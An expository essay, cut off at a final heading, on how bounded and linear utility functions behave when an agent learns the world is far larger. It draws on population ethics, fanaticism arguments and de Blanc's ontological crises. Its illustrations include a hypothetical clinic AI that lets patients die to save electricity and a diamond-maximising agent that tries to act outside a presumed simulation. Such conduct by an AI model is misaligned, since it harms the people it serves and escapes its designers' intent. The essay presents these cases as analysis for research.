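# How utility functions that care about scale behave when an agent learns that the world is much larger

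## What it means for an everyday action to become negligible

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. The function is scope-sensitive if it assigns higher numbers to outcomes that contain more of what the agent values, though not necessarily in proportion. Suppose an artificial agent with such a function manages a clinic's supplies and values the number of lives going well. It believes that one million lives are going well, and each week it orders the antibiotics that keep five patients alive. Then it learns that the world is far larger than it had assumed, and that a trillion lives are going well. The patients and the antibiotics are the same as before, but does saving the five still matter to the agent?

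Whether an everyday action matters less in a much larger world depends on what "matter" means for an agent that cares about scale. Expected utility theory gives the word a fairly exact sense. The action may seem to matter much less, perhaps not at all, because an effect of five is tiny next to a total of a million million.

### Expected utility

An agent rarely knows for certain what its act will bring about, so the theory evaluates each act by the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the act's expected utility, EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. According to two companion entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental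 rationality, though it faces challenges from, among other things, unbounded value and aversion to risk.

The usual justification for ranking options by expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, and never reverses a clear preference because of a small enough change in the probabilities. Suppose also that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change its preference between them. Then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Because the theorem derives this function from the agent's preferences, utility on this reading represents what the agent would choose, not how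 strongly it feels.

An agent's preferences fix its utilities only up to a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying every utility by the same positive number and then adding the same constant to each. Denti (2015) goes through the short proof in *Expected Utility*. In the clinic example, a local supplier will certainly deliver enough antibiotics for five patients, while a cheaper supplier has an even chance of delivering enough for eight and otherwise delivers nothing. If each life saved counts as 1, the local supplier has an expected utility of 5 and the cheaper one has 4. If we double every utility and add 100, the local supplier has 110 and the cheaper one has 108 (half of 116 plus half of 100). The gap grows from 1 to 2, but the agent still picks the local supplier. If we instead divide the original utilities by a million, the gap shrinks to one millionth and the choice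 is still the same. The constant cancels because it adds equally to both sides, and the multiplier changes the size of the gap but not its sign.

A constant added to a utility function must be added to the utility of every outcome, which is easy to forget. In the forum post *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, vanilla ice cream has a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, so an even chance of chocolate or no ice cream is worth 4 and is better than certain vanilla. Adding 4 only to the two flavours wrongly reverses the preference, because vanilla is then worth 7 and the gamble only 6. The utility of no ice cream must also rise from 0 to 4, which makes the gamble worth 8, still more than vanilla. People can make the same mistake about a large world. The million million other lives go well whether or not the five patients survive, so a fair comparison counts them on both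 sides.

Other changes to the numbers do alter choices, even when they keep all the outcomes in order. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry 5, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The choice changes because the middle outcome used to lie halfway between the worst and the best, and now lies a third of the way up. Shrinking every gap in the same proportion would not change the choice, so a larger world can change what an agent does among the same options only by changing the relative spacing of their outcomes or the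 probabilities.

### A small share of the total

Someone who calls the five patients negligible might mean that they are a small share of all the lives going well, that saving them makes a small difference to the agent's utility, or that something else the agent could do outweighs saving them. One of these claims can be true while another is false, but they are hard to tell apart in everyday talk.

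The simplest measure is the action's share of the total. The background, B, is the amount of the valued thing that exists whatever the agent does. For the clinic agent, B rises from one million to one trillion, so the five patients' share of the total falls from five in a million to five in a trillion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) uses a similar idea in population ethics, a "background population" that our choices do not affect, and argues that the real one may be large enough to matter in practice.

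Philosophers debate this kind of smallness under the name of cosmic insignificance. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, distinguishes value from significance. A pain is bad because of how it feels, so it is exactly as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one. Significance is how much attention a thing deserves, which depends on what else of value is in view. For example, a tragedy that fills pages of a local newspaper may get a footnote in the county's history and no mention in the nation's, even though the value of what happened is the same in all three.

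Kahane concludes from this that if humanity is alone, the size of the universe takes nothing away from its significance, because empty space contains nothing that competes with it for attention. Humanity may then be the only thing in the cosmos that matters. If many other intelligent beings exist, its significance is massively diluted. Individuals are already in that position among billions of other people, hence his remark that "insignificance is other people." On this account, the clinic agent's patients would be as significant as ever if it learned of any number of barren galaxies, but less significant if it learned of a million million other lives, because those lives have value too.

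Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, disputes this diagnosis. He observes that writers who lament our insignificance dwell on how small and brief we are and never mention alien neighbours. When he imagines a lifeless universe, he feels no less insignificant, and if anything more so. He thinks the feeling comes from our lack of causal power, which need not affect the things we care about, since most of them are on Earth. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, replies by imagining a device that lets us shift the orbits of planets in distant galaxies where no life exists or ever could. Our causal reach would be immense, but using it would be pointless. The reply seems right about which kind of importance is worth wanting, but it does less to explain why the feeling Hughes describes should persist in an empty universe.

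In the same paper, Kahane says that a thing's importance depends on how much difference it makes to the value of some domain, compared with the other things in that domain. In simple cases, he suggests, importance is like a fixed amount divided among the contributors in proportion to what each adds. For example, Ben Jonson would have been a more important playwright if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's plays and influence had stayed the same. Kahane also distinguishes between having no importance and having too little to count as important. Even in a densely populated universe, he says, we would still make our small difference.

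*On Keeping Things in Proportion* (Lovett and Riedener, 2019) explores the view that a thing's importance, meaning how much it is fitting to care about it, depends on its share of the world's total value. Suppose you give a hundred dollars to the Red Cross, and the money gets food to Joanna, a drought victim. You have saved her life, which seems very important until you realise that millions are at risk of starvation and you have saved a tiny proportion of them. On this view, the more there is that matters, the less one can fittingly care about each part of it.

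Even if they are right, a clinic agent that ranks its options by their share of the total has no reason to stop ordering antibiotics. Saving five patients still has five times the share of saving one, however large the world is. Dividing the value of every option by the same positive total doesn't change which one the agent chooses. This assumes that the total is common ground. An agent that is unsure how large the world is, and divides the value in each possible world by that world's own total, may well choose differently. Dilution would also change the behaviour of an agent that acted only on matters whose importance exceeded some fixed threshold. Human attention may work a little like that. An agent that maximises expected utility has no such threshold, and the size of the total affects its choices only through the utilities themselves.

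### A small difference in utility

But those utilities may flatten out. The marginal utility of a good is the utility that one more unit adds, given what already exists. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the marginal utility of money falls as a person gets richer. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper would be foolish to do so, because his first 9,000 ducats are worth far more to him than the next 11,000.

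Whether an agent values lives in this way is up to its preferences. The clinic agent could have any of the following functions, where x is the total number of lives going well:

- the linear function, x itself
- u(x) = x/(x + K)
- v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/K), where e is about 2.718

The constant K is one million lives, and it sets the scale on which u and v flatten. The linear function gives every number of lives a finite utility, but it is unbounded, so a large enough number of lives has a utility above any value you name. The functions u and v are bounded between 0 and 1. At one million lives, u is 0.5 and v is about 0.63. Both keep rising as the number of lives grows but never reach 1, and this flattening near the upper bound is called saturation. When x is much smaller than K, both are close to x/K, so an agent in a small enough world would behave almost as if its utility were linear.

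All three functions are scope-sensitive, since more lives always count for more, but they differ enormously in what they assign to the five patients.

| Function | Utility added by saving five when B is one million | Utility added when B is one million million |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, x | 5 | 5 |
| u(x) = x/(x + K) | 0.00000125 | about 5 × 10^(−18) |
| v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/K) | about 0.00000184 | about 10^(−434,300) |

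Values can be compared along a row but not down a column, because each function can be multiplied by its own constant. The news changes nothing for the linear agent. Under u, the utility of saving five lives falls by a factor of 250 billion. Far above K, the marginal utility of u shrinks with the square of the total, so each life counts for a hundredth as much in a world ten times larger. Under v, marginal utility shrinks by a factor of e with every further million lives. After a trillion more lives, the fraction left is a decimal point followed by more than 434,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

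If everything else is equal, an expected utility maximiser will always order the clinic's antibiotics, even though doing so raises its expected utility by only 5 × 10^(−18). Multiplying u by 10^18 would make the difference 5 without changing any preference, so the small size of the original figure is no reason for the agent to do nothing. A commenter on the forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, which defends bounded utility, argues that an agent close to its maximum would care less and less about each new thing until it sank into a torpor of "utility death". That is easy to imagine for a person, but it does not follow for an expected utility maximiser.

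The same commenter has a better objection. A bound low enough to affect practical decisions makes the function look insensitive to scope, while a bound high enough to avoid this is indistinguishable in practice from no bound. With K at one million lives, u and v clearly have the first problem. Few people would say on reflection that the second million million lives add almost nothing. The post describes its author's opposite intuition about his own values: when he tries to imagine ever better utopias, the improvements level off, as they never would for someone who simply counted paper clips. This is evidence about one person's preferences, and expected utility theory allows both preferences that level off and preferences that don't.

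A utility difference of exactly zero, unlike a very small one, gives an agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Take an agent that counts lives up to one million and gives no weight to any beyond that. At one million million lives, it is indifferent between placing the order that saves the five patients and leaving them to die. Unlike u and v, its function has reached its ceiling. Infinite totals can produce the same tie, and so can rounding in a computer, where a difference of 5 × 10^(−18) between two numbers close to 1 disappears.

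### Another option that outweighs it

Unless two options are exactly tied, an ideal agent gives up an act only for something it prefers. Suppose the clinic's delivery van could instead take vaccine to a region the agent had not known about and save five hundred people there, but it can make only one trip. Under all three functions, the agent sends the van to the region, and the five patients go without. The linear agent values saving them exactly as much as it did last week, and their share of the total plays no part in its decision. It changed its behaviour because it found a better use for the van. If it had learned of the same distant people but had no way to help them, it would have sent the antibiotics as usual.

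Even a trivial benefit can outweigh saving the patients. Suppose the agent also cares very slightly about saving electricity, and placing an order uses electricity that it values at 10^(−9) units of utility. With a background of one million lives, an agent with the function u gains more than a thousand times that by saving five patients, so it places the order. With a background of one trillion lives, the gain is only 5 × 10^(−18), and the value of the electricity is two hundred million times larger. The agent therefore lets the patients die to save a little electricity, although it values electricity no more than before.

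## A larger world that the agent cannot affect

Saving electricity could outweigh saving the patients only because the agent valued it separately from lives. Now suppose that the agent values only the number of lives going well, and that no order it places can add to the newly discovered lives or take any away. These lives belong to the background, B, which is the same under every option. Whether the size of B still affects the agent's choices depends on the shape of its utility function and on how much risk the options carry.

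### Where the background cancels

For an agent with a linear function, an option that adds x lives has a utility of B + x, so its expected utility is B plus the expected value of x. When the agent compares two options, B appears on both sides and drops out:

EU(A) − EU(A′) = (B + E[x | A]) − (B + E[x | A′]) = E[x | A] − E[x | A′]

B also cancels if the agent has only probabilities for it. The expected background appears on both sides of the comparison, so it drops out as long as it is finite, even if large backgrounds are correlated with successful orders. The linear agent can therefore run the clinic without any view about how many people live elsewhere.

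Under u(x) = x/(x + K), with K at one million, the marginal utility of a life falls from 2.5 × 10^(−7) to about 10^(−18) as B rises from one million to a trillion. It falls for every life the agent could save, so saving five is still worth about five times as much as saving one. The ratio is 4.99999 in the smaller world and even closer to five in the larger one. If the agent is certain of each option's outcome, only the order of the totals matters, so any function that always rises with the number of lives gives the same ranking as the linear one.

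### How the size of the world changes the agent's caution

Now suppose that one programme will certainly add a million lives that go well, while another has an even chance of adding three million and otherwise adds none. The linear agent takes the gamble because it adds 1.5 million on average.

With a background of one million, an agent with the function u takes the sure programme, which brings the total to two million and gives a utility of 0.667. The gamble leads either to four million (0.8) or to the original one million (0.5), for an average of 0.650. With a background of a trillion, the sure programme raises utility by about 10^(−12) and the gamble raises it by about 1.5 × 10^(−12) on average, so the agent gambles. The programmes now lie on a stretch of the curve that is almost straight, where almost only the average outcome matters. The programmes tie at 0.75 when the background is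 two million, and in any larger world the agent gambles.

An agent with the function v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/K) prefers the sure programme to the gamble whatever the size of the world. Adding x lives to the B that already exist raises its utility by e^(−B/K) × (1 − e^(−x/K)), and the first factor is the same for every option. Without that factor, the sure programme is worth 0.632 and the gamble 0.475. Marginal utility falls the most in a large world under this function, yet the agent's choices stay the same, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes.

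Economists measure caution about small gambles by −U″/U′, the rate at which marginal utility falls relative to its own size. This is 2/(x + K) for u and 1/K for v. At one million lives both equal one in a million, so the two agents are equally cautious about small risks. At a trillion lives the measure is half a million times smaller for u and unchanged for v. Among smooth functions that always rise, only linear and exponential ones keep this measure constant, so with any other function the agent's attitude to some risk depends on the background.

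Unlike a linear agent, the agent with u is still cautious. In the world of a trillion lives, it prefers a trillion more for certain to an even chance of three trillion more, and it prefers slightly more than a trillion for certain to an even chance of any number. Its caution now applies to stakes as large as the background. Under v, the caution stays at the scale of K. In a world of any size, the agent prefers 700,000 lives for certain to an even chance of any number.

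### When the agent values the average

Some agents might care about average welfare. If n people at welfare level w join N people whose average is a, the average changes by n(w − a)/(N + n). A larger N makes this change smaller. A higher a can turn an improvement into a loss, so even a choice without risk can depend on people whom the agent cannot affect.

An agent that maximizes average welfare gives little weight to the number of people in a small world, but much more in a large one. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. One policy would raise them all to 2, and another would create some number of new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the first policy gives the higher average however many people the second creates. If the second creates a trillion, the averages are 2 and about 1.495. Now add a background of 10^20 lives with a welfare of 0. Improving the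 existing lives raises the overall average by 10^(−10), while creating the trillion raises it by 1.5 × 10^(−8), which is 150 times as much and the same ratio as the gains in total welfare. The ranking reverses once the background exceeds about 3.4 billion such lives.

If the background contains |Z| lives with average welfare c, and the agent adds a group of lives X, the overall average exceeds c by V(X)/(|X| + |Z|), where V(X) is the sum of (welfare − c) over the lives in X. When |Z| is far larger than any group the agent could add, the denominator is practically the same for every option, so the agent ranks the options by V(X). Philosophers call this ranking critical-level utilitarianism, in which a life improves the world if its welfare is above the critical level c, and each such life counts separately.

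Tarsney and Thomas prove this convergence and extend it to other rankings of worlds that are not simple sums over lives. They assume that the number of lives is finite, that the same background exists whichever option the agent takes, and that some feature of the background stays fixed as its size grows. How large the background must be depends on the options.

| Ranking of worlds | Fixed feature of the background | What the ranking approaches |
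|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | Average, c | Critical-level utilitarianism with level c |
| Average welfare times a rising but bounded function of population size | Average, c | Critical-level utilitarianism with level c |
| Total or average welfare minus a penalty for inequality | Whole distribution of welfare | A sum over lives, which in the main examples gives extra weight to the worse off |
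| Sum with smaller weights for better-off people, levelling off above zero | Narrower conditions | Total utilitarianism |
| The same, with weights that shrink geometrically towards zero | Narrower conditions | Absolute priority for the worse off, which is not a sum over lives |

For the first three rows, they show that both the order of the options and the relative sizes of the differences between them converge. Risky choices depend on those sizes. If each option has finitely many possible outcomes and the agent is certain that the background is large enough, the original ranking and its limit give the higher expected value to the same option. The function u approaches the linear function in the same sense, but v doesn't, so a large background doesn't guarantee that an agent will come to treat lives additively.

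The size of the real background population depends on which creatures have welfare. Tarsney and Thomas take 10^11 as a low estimate of the number of wild mammals alive at any time, assume that a tenth of them die each year, and multiply by the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. This gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals, compared with fewer than 10^10 living humans. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. Weighting the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces their count to about 10^13, which is still a thousand times the human population.

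They suggest, with much less confidence, that the background may be larger than any population our descendants could create. The universe appears to be at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach in principle, so if life arises independently in many places, over 99 per cent of that life is beyond our influence. They can say little about how well those lives go. If most of the background consists of small animals that die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative. If it consists mainly of advanced civilisations, the average could be anything. An agent that values the average could therefore be fairly sure that the number of lives it adds matters enormously, without knowing whether adding a moderately happy life makes things better or worse.

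They also calculate how much welfare the present generation should give up to make an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, slightly less likely. In their example, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, avoiding the catastrophe would bring 10^17 future people with a welfare of 2, and the chance of catastrophe is one half. With no background population, an agent that maximises expected average welfare would give up two billionths of a unit of welfare per living person to cut the risk by one in a billion. With a background of 10^13 lives at welfare 0, it would give up about four millionths. With 10^20 such lives, it would give up about 0.02, or two per cent of everyone's welfare, which is almost exactly the figure for critical-level utilitarianism. Adding this largest background, which nobody can affect, makes the agent value the future ten million times more, relative to the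 present, than it would with no background.

### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Many philosophers find this kind of dependence absurd. Jefferson McMahan published an objection to it in 1981 that people often credit to Derek Parfit. In his example, someone who wants to raise average welfare is deciding whether to have a child. The child will raise the average only if its life goes better than the average life in all of history, so the would-be parent has a reason to study how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

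Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, turns this Egyptology objection against agents that care about the total but have a utility function that flattens. He defends fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good, however tiny, is better than a certain modest good if the uncertain good is large enough. A bounded utility function is one of the usual ways to avoid that view, and he wants to show its drawbacks. He appeals to a principle he calls Background Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same fixed outcome to both.

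The function u violates this principle. Suppose the agent knows of 1.5 million lives going well that it can't affect, and historians disagree about whether an ancient city contained 300,000 more or 700,000 more. In the first case the background is 1.8 million, and the agent should take the sure million. In the second it is 2.2 million, and the agent should take the even chance of three million. The agent would therefore pay for an excavation before deciding, even though nothing it does will change the city's history.

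An agent with v gains nothing from the excavation, but it fails another of Wilkinson's tests, Scale Independence. This test requires that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same positive number not change their order. The agent prefers a sure million to an even chance of three million, but it prefers an even chance of three thousand to a sure thousand.

Wilkinson has a further argument against people who accept Background Independence but reject fanaticism. Suppose a safe option is worth a modest amount s, and a risky option with a tiny probability p of an enormous gain is no better, however large the gain. Wilkinson adds the same uncertain background to both options. This background follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no average. If the curve is wide enough (a scale of s/p will do) and the possible gain is large enough, then with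 the background included, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. The risky option is then the better choice by stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anyone disputes.

So these people must prefer the risky option while they are uncertain about the past. Wilkinson moves the example to the Indus Valley civilisation, about which we know even less than about Egypt, and imagines years of research that would settle the value of everything that happened there. Whatever the researchers found, Background Independence would make the risky option no better than the safe one. He argues that an agent that knows this in advance should not need to do the research before changing its mind. He calls this the Indology objection.

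The argument doesn't affect the clinic agent, because it works only if the background could be arbitrarily bad, and the number of lives going well can't fall below zero. The safe option therefore guarantees a minimum total that the risky one can't match, and stochastic dominance no longer favours the risky one. More generally, an agent that maximises the expected value of a bounded function can never face the Indology predicament, because if the safe option would be at least as good after every possible discovery, it is at least as good on average before any of them. Such an agent may still be open to the Egyptology objection, as the agent with u is.

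Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give a version that catches v as well. They call a theory timid if it sometimes lets a slight drop in the probability of a good outcome outweigh any increase in its size. For agents that maximise expected utility, this amounts to having a utility function that is bounded above. Their argument uses a distant event whose uncertainty lines up with the uncertainty of the options. Here is a case with numbers chosen to suit v:

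| | Chance of 1 in 2 | Chance of 1 in 4 trillion | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a distant galaxy, whatever the agent does | 30 million | 0 | 0 |
| Large project adds | 3 × 10^19 | 0 | 0 |
| Small project adds | 0 | 30 million | 0 |

The large project would create a trillion times as many lives as the small one, and it is two trillion times as likely to succeed. But it succeeds only if the distant galaxy already contains 30 million good lives, and in that case v is so close to its ceiling that no number of further lives can add more than 10^(−13). The small project succeeds when the galaxy is empty, so its lives add almost a full unit. Its expected value is therefore about five times higher. Without the galaxy, the agent would choose the large project. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory leads to some case with this structure.

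It is an extreme case, because the distant lives exist in exactly the circumstances in which the large project succeeds. A similar distortion can appear whenever an agent is unsure how large the background is. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a happy past but can't quite rule out that someone falsified the records. An agent with a bounded function may pass over a benefit to everyone alive in order to help a few people in the unlikely event that the past was terrible, because only then is there much utility left to gain. If the clinic agent has the function u and gives one chance in a million to the news of the large world being false, it would rather save one patient only if the news is false than five only if it is true. The first option is worth about 2.5 × 10^(−13) and the second 5 × 10^(−18). (Long shots and threats that involve the rest of the world are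 a separate matter, because there the agent might affect it.)

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the principle behind such objections, separability, can't be right in general. Under separability, if one prospect is better than another nearby, it stays better when we add the same distant prospect to both, even an uncertain one. Take a gamble W that yields 2^n happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in each possible outcome, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one nearby and one far away, are better than X nearby and Y far away. But Russell links X and Y with one extra coin toss. If it lands heads, X yields one life and Y yields one life fewer than twice what W yields, and if tails, the other way round. Either way, X and Y together yield exactly as many lives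 as the two copies of W, so neither pair can be better.

If the number of happy lives is all that matters, separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, and Russell would rather give up separability. He responds to the Indology objection in the same way. Its premises include stochastic dominance and the principle that nobody should prefer an option they would not prefer after any possible discovery. Together these imply that fanaticism is false, so the objection can't establish fanaticism.

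This removes much of the reason to accept the general principle, but it doesn't make the clinic agent's behaviour look any more sensible. Russell's contradiction needs gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance, and is enough for Beckstead and Thomas's argument. Russell leaves open whether there is a reason to accept the restricted principle that isn't also a reason to accept the full one. In any case, these are objections to an ethical theory. An agent with u that asks about ancient cities has consistent preferences and satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, however odd its priorities may seem.

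### Does everything rescale?

Defenders of bounded utility can also reply that the background makes less difference than it seems to. In a large world, the good an agent can do is worth less, but so are the resources it would give up to do it. If both shrink in the same proportion, the agent can ignore the Egyptians when deciding what to do.

For v this is exactly right as long as the background is independent of the options. It holds even if the agent is uncertain about B, because the agent can replace the common factor e^(−B/K) with its average. For u it is approximately right when every option is small compared with the background, because each option then lies on a nearly straight part of the curve. A bounded function can also be practically linear with either background if its bound is very distant. If K were 10^30 instead of one million, for example, the agent would take the even chance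 of three million in both cases. The reply fails when the background moves the agent from a curved part of the function to a straight one, when the stakes are as large as the background, or when the background's size is correlated with an option's success. It also fails for anything the agent values separately from lives, such as the electricity.

Another idea is to remove the background before doing any averaging. Relative expectation theory, which the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed, tells an agent to compare two options case by case: subtract one option's utility from the other's in each possible state of the world, then average the differences. The theory can compare some gambles whose expected utilities are both infinite, such as two that differ by one unit in every state. For a bounded function it changes nothing, because both averages are finite and the average of the differences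 equals the difference of the averages:

Σ P(s) × [U(A, s) − U(A′, s)] = Σ P(s) × U(A, s) − Σ P(s) × U(A′, s)

Subtracting one programme's utility from the other's does not cancel the background, because both utilities depend on it. With a background of one million, the gamble yields 0.133 more utility than the sure million if it succeeds and 0.167 less if it fails. The average difference is −0.017, which matches the difference between their expected utilities of 0.650 and 0.667. With a background of a trillion, the average difference is small but positive.

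To get rid of it, an agent would have to subtract numbers of lives first and then apply the bounded function to the difference. That is a different theory, and it can produce circular preferences. Suppose three states are equally likely, and that programme P adds 0, 1 or 2 million lives in them, Q adds 1, 2 or 0, and R adds 2, 0 or 1. The agent values a difference of d lives at d/(|d| + K), with K equal to one million, so a difference of one million counts for 1/2 and two million for 2/3. Q does better than P by one million in two states and worse by two million in the third. The two gains add up to 1 and the loss is only 2/3, so the agent prefers Q to P. By the same reasoning, it prefers R to Q and P to R.

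The agent could avoid the circle by measuring every option against a single baseline, such as doing nothing, so that it values only its own contribution. But it would then be wrongly cautious about risk to its contribution rather than risk to the total number of good lives. Suppose a million lives are going well, and a distant region will contain either three million more or none, with equal probability. One programme adds a million lives either way. Another adds three million, but only if the region turns out to be empty. The second programme guarantees a total of four million, while the first leaves either two million or five million, which is riskier and averages only 3.5 million. Under u, an agent that values only its own contribution still picks the first, because the expected utility of that contribution is 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the second.

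Counting only the part of the world that one's actions could influence has a similar drawback. Tarsney and Thomas give an example with two agents that each maximise average welfare in their own futures. The first must create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will be dead before the second agent acts, or one with a welfare of −1, who will live alongside the people that the second agent creates. The second then creates either three people with a welfare of 5 or one with a welfare of 6. If the first agent creates the better-off person, the second will ignore that person and create only one, for an average of 3 by the first agent's count. If the first creates the worse-off person, the second will create three to dilute the harm, for an average of 3.5. So the first agent creates the worse-off person, even though both agents would prefer the better-off person followed by the three happy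 ones to this outcome. Tarsney and Thomas add that the restriction may not shrink the background much, since most choices barely alter how many wild animals, or even people, will live at each level of welfare over the next century.

Russell describes a model that does keep distant events out of nearby choices. It adds together two bounded utility functions, one for what happens nearby and one for what happens far away. Learning about the far part therefore doesn't change how the agent compares nearby options, however uncertain it is about that part. But lives then count differently depending on where they are. Suppose the clinic agent uses u for each part, with a million lives going well nearby and a trillion far away. Saving the five patients adds 1.25 × 10^(−6) to its utility. Adding any number of good lives to the far part would add less than 10^(−6), so if the agent became able to help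 people there, it would still choose to save the five patients, no matter how many distant people it could save instead.

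## How a goal is carried over into a larger model of the world

So far the clinic agent has counted the newly discovered lives among the lives going well. But a utility function takes its inputs from a model of the world, and in the agent's old model every life was in the region it knew. "The number of lives going well" and "the number of lives going well in this region" were therefore always equal. In the new model the first is a trillion and the second is a million. The agent's old preferences fit both, so it now has to decide which of them it valued.

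### De Blanc's translation between models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its goal may have no clear meaning. An ontology is the set of states and objects that make up a model. In one of his examples, an agent that knows classical physics tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms, it must translate its goal before it can evaluate anything. An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its own sensory inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same in every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the environment, and the inputs are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

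His own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The old and new models share the same actions and observations but can have different numbers of states. The method looks for a map φ that assigns each new state s a probability distribution over the old states o. The utility of s is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

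U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

To find φ, de Blanc uses only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. He pairs φ with a second map from old states to new ones. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. He measures the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

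He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the left end with the old left end, the right end with the old right end, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third. Only the right end therefore has a utility of 1, as most people would expect.

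This goal concerns a landmark that both corridors have, but a goal that depends on size carries over less well. Suppose the agent had valued its distance from the left end, so that the four squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. With the same map, the five squares are worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. Each step into or out of the middle square adds about half as much as a step used to, and the end of the longer corridor is worth no more than the end of the shorter one. Since every new utility is an average of old ones, no state can be worth more than the best state in the old model, even if the original goal was linear. The agent's attitude to risk also changes. It would leave the fourth square, worth 2, for an even chance of the third or the fifth, worth about 2.25 on average, whereas an agent that counted squares in the new corridor would be indifferent. The limit on utility also applies to the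 clinic agent. If its old model had states for at most ten million lives, no world in its new model could be worth more than ten million.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He leaves open how to handle new sensors, continuous models or time steps of different lengths. He also suggests another approach, in which the agent has a single model, knows the utilities of only some of its states, and generalises to the rest. The clinic agent would then have to extrapolate from worlds of about a million lives to worlds of a trillion, and many functions that fit the known utilities in the first range give different utilities in the second.

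### One goal in four wordings

The more explicitly a goal is stated, the less has to be decided when translating it into the larger model. The table shows the utility of saving the five patients under four wordings of the goal, for an agent that is certain how many lives there are. Except for the threshold wording, each applies the flattening function x/(x + K), with K set to one million, to a different count. The clinic has 2,000 patients.

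| What the agent values | World of one million lives | World of a trillion lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total: lives going well anywhere | 1.25 × 10^(−6) | 5 × 10^(−18) |
| Threshold: 1 if at least a billion lives go well, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local target: patients of this clinic whose lives go well | about 5 × 10^(−6) | about 5 × 10^(−6) |
| Gain: lives going well beyond the number if it placed no orders | about 5 × 10^(−6) | about 5 × 10^(−6) |

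The threshold agent had no reason to order the antibiotics even before the news, because five more lives would have left the total far short of a billion. After the news, it loses interest in large projects too. A scheme with one chance in a thousand of bringing the total to a billion used to be worth 0.001 and is now worth nothing, because the total is already above a billion. Harm doesn't matter to it either, since 999 billion people could die without taking the total below the threshold. When its options don't change whether the threshold is met, the agent chooses between them based on anything else it values, such as electricity.

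A little doubt makes the difference positive again. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the news is false, and that if it is, every total up to two billion is equally likely. Saving five patients matters only if the other lives fall just short of a billion, so saving them is worth 2.5 × 10^(−15). The electricity is still worth far more, at 10^(−9), so the agent lets the patients die to save it. An agent that valued only the threshold would place the order, but only because of the one-in-a-million chance that the news is false.

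Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an extreme case of this behaviour. Suppose designers build an agent to make as much diamond as possible, define diamond by the bonds between carbon atoms, and allow the agent only hypotheses in which atoms are the basic parts of the universe. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, it concludes that a giant computer made of basic atoms is simulating that physics, and it tries to make diamonds outside the simulation. It would do the same if it could believe in universes made of quarks but gave all of them the same utility.

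None of this affects an agent with the local target, because its utility function doesn't take the background as an input. For the same reason, the agent ignores the five hundred distant people its van could save. Its designers still have to specify what "this clinic" means, because a large enough world might contain another clinic that fits the same description. They would do better to identify the clinic by its relation to the agent, for instance as the one whose orders the agent places.

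The gain stays the same only if the agent takes its baseline from the new model. If it measures gains from the million lives in its old records, it credits itself with almost a trillion lives it did nothing to bring about. Saving the five is then worth 5 × 10^(−18), the same as when utility depends on the total.

### Physics or everyday objects

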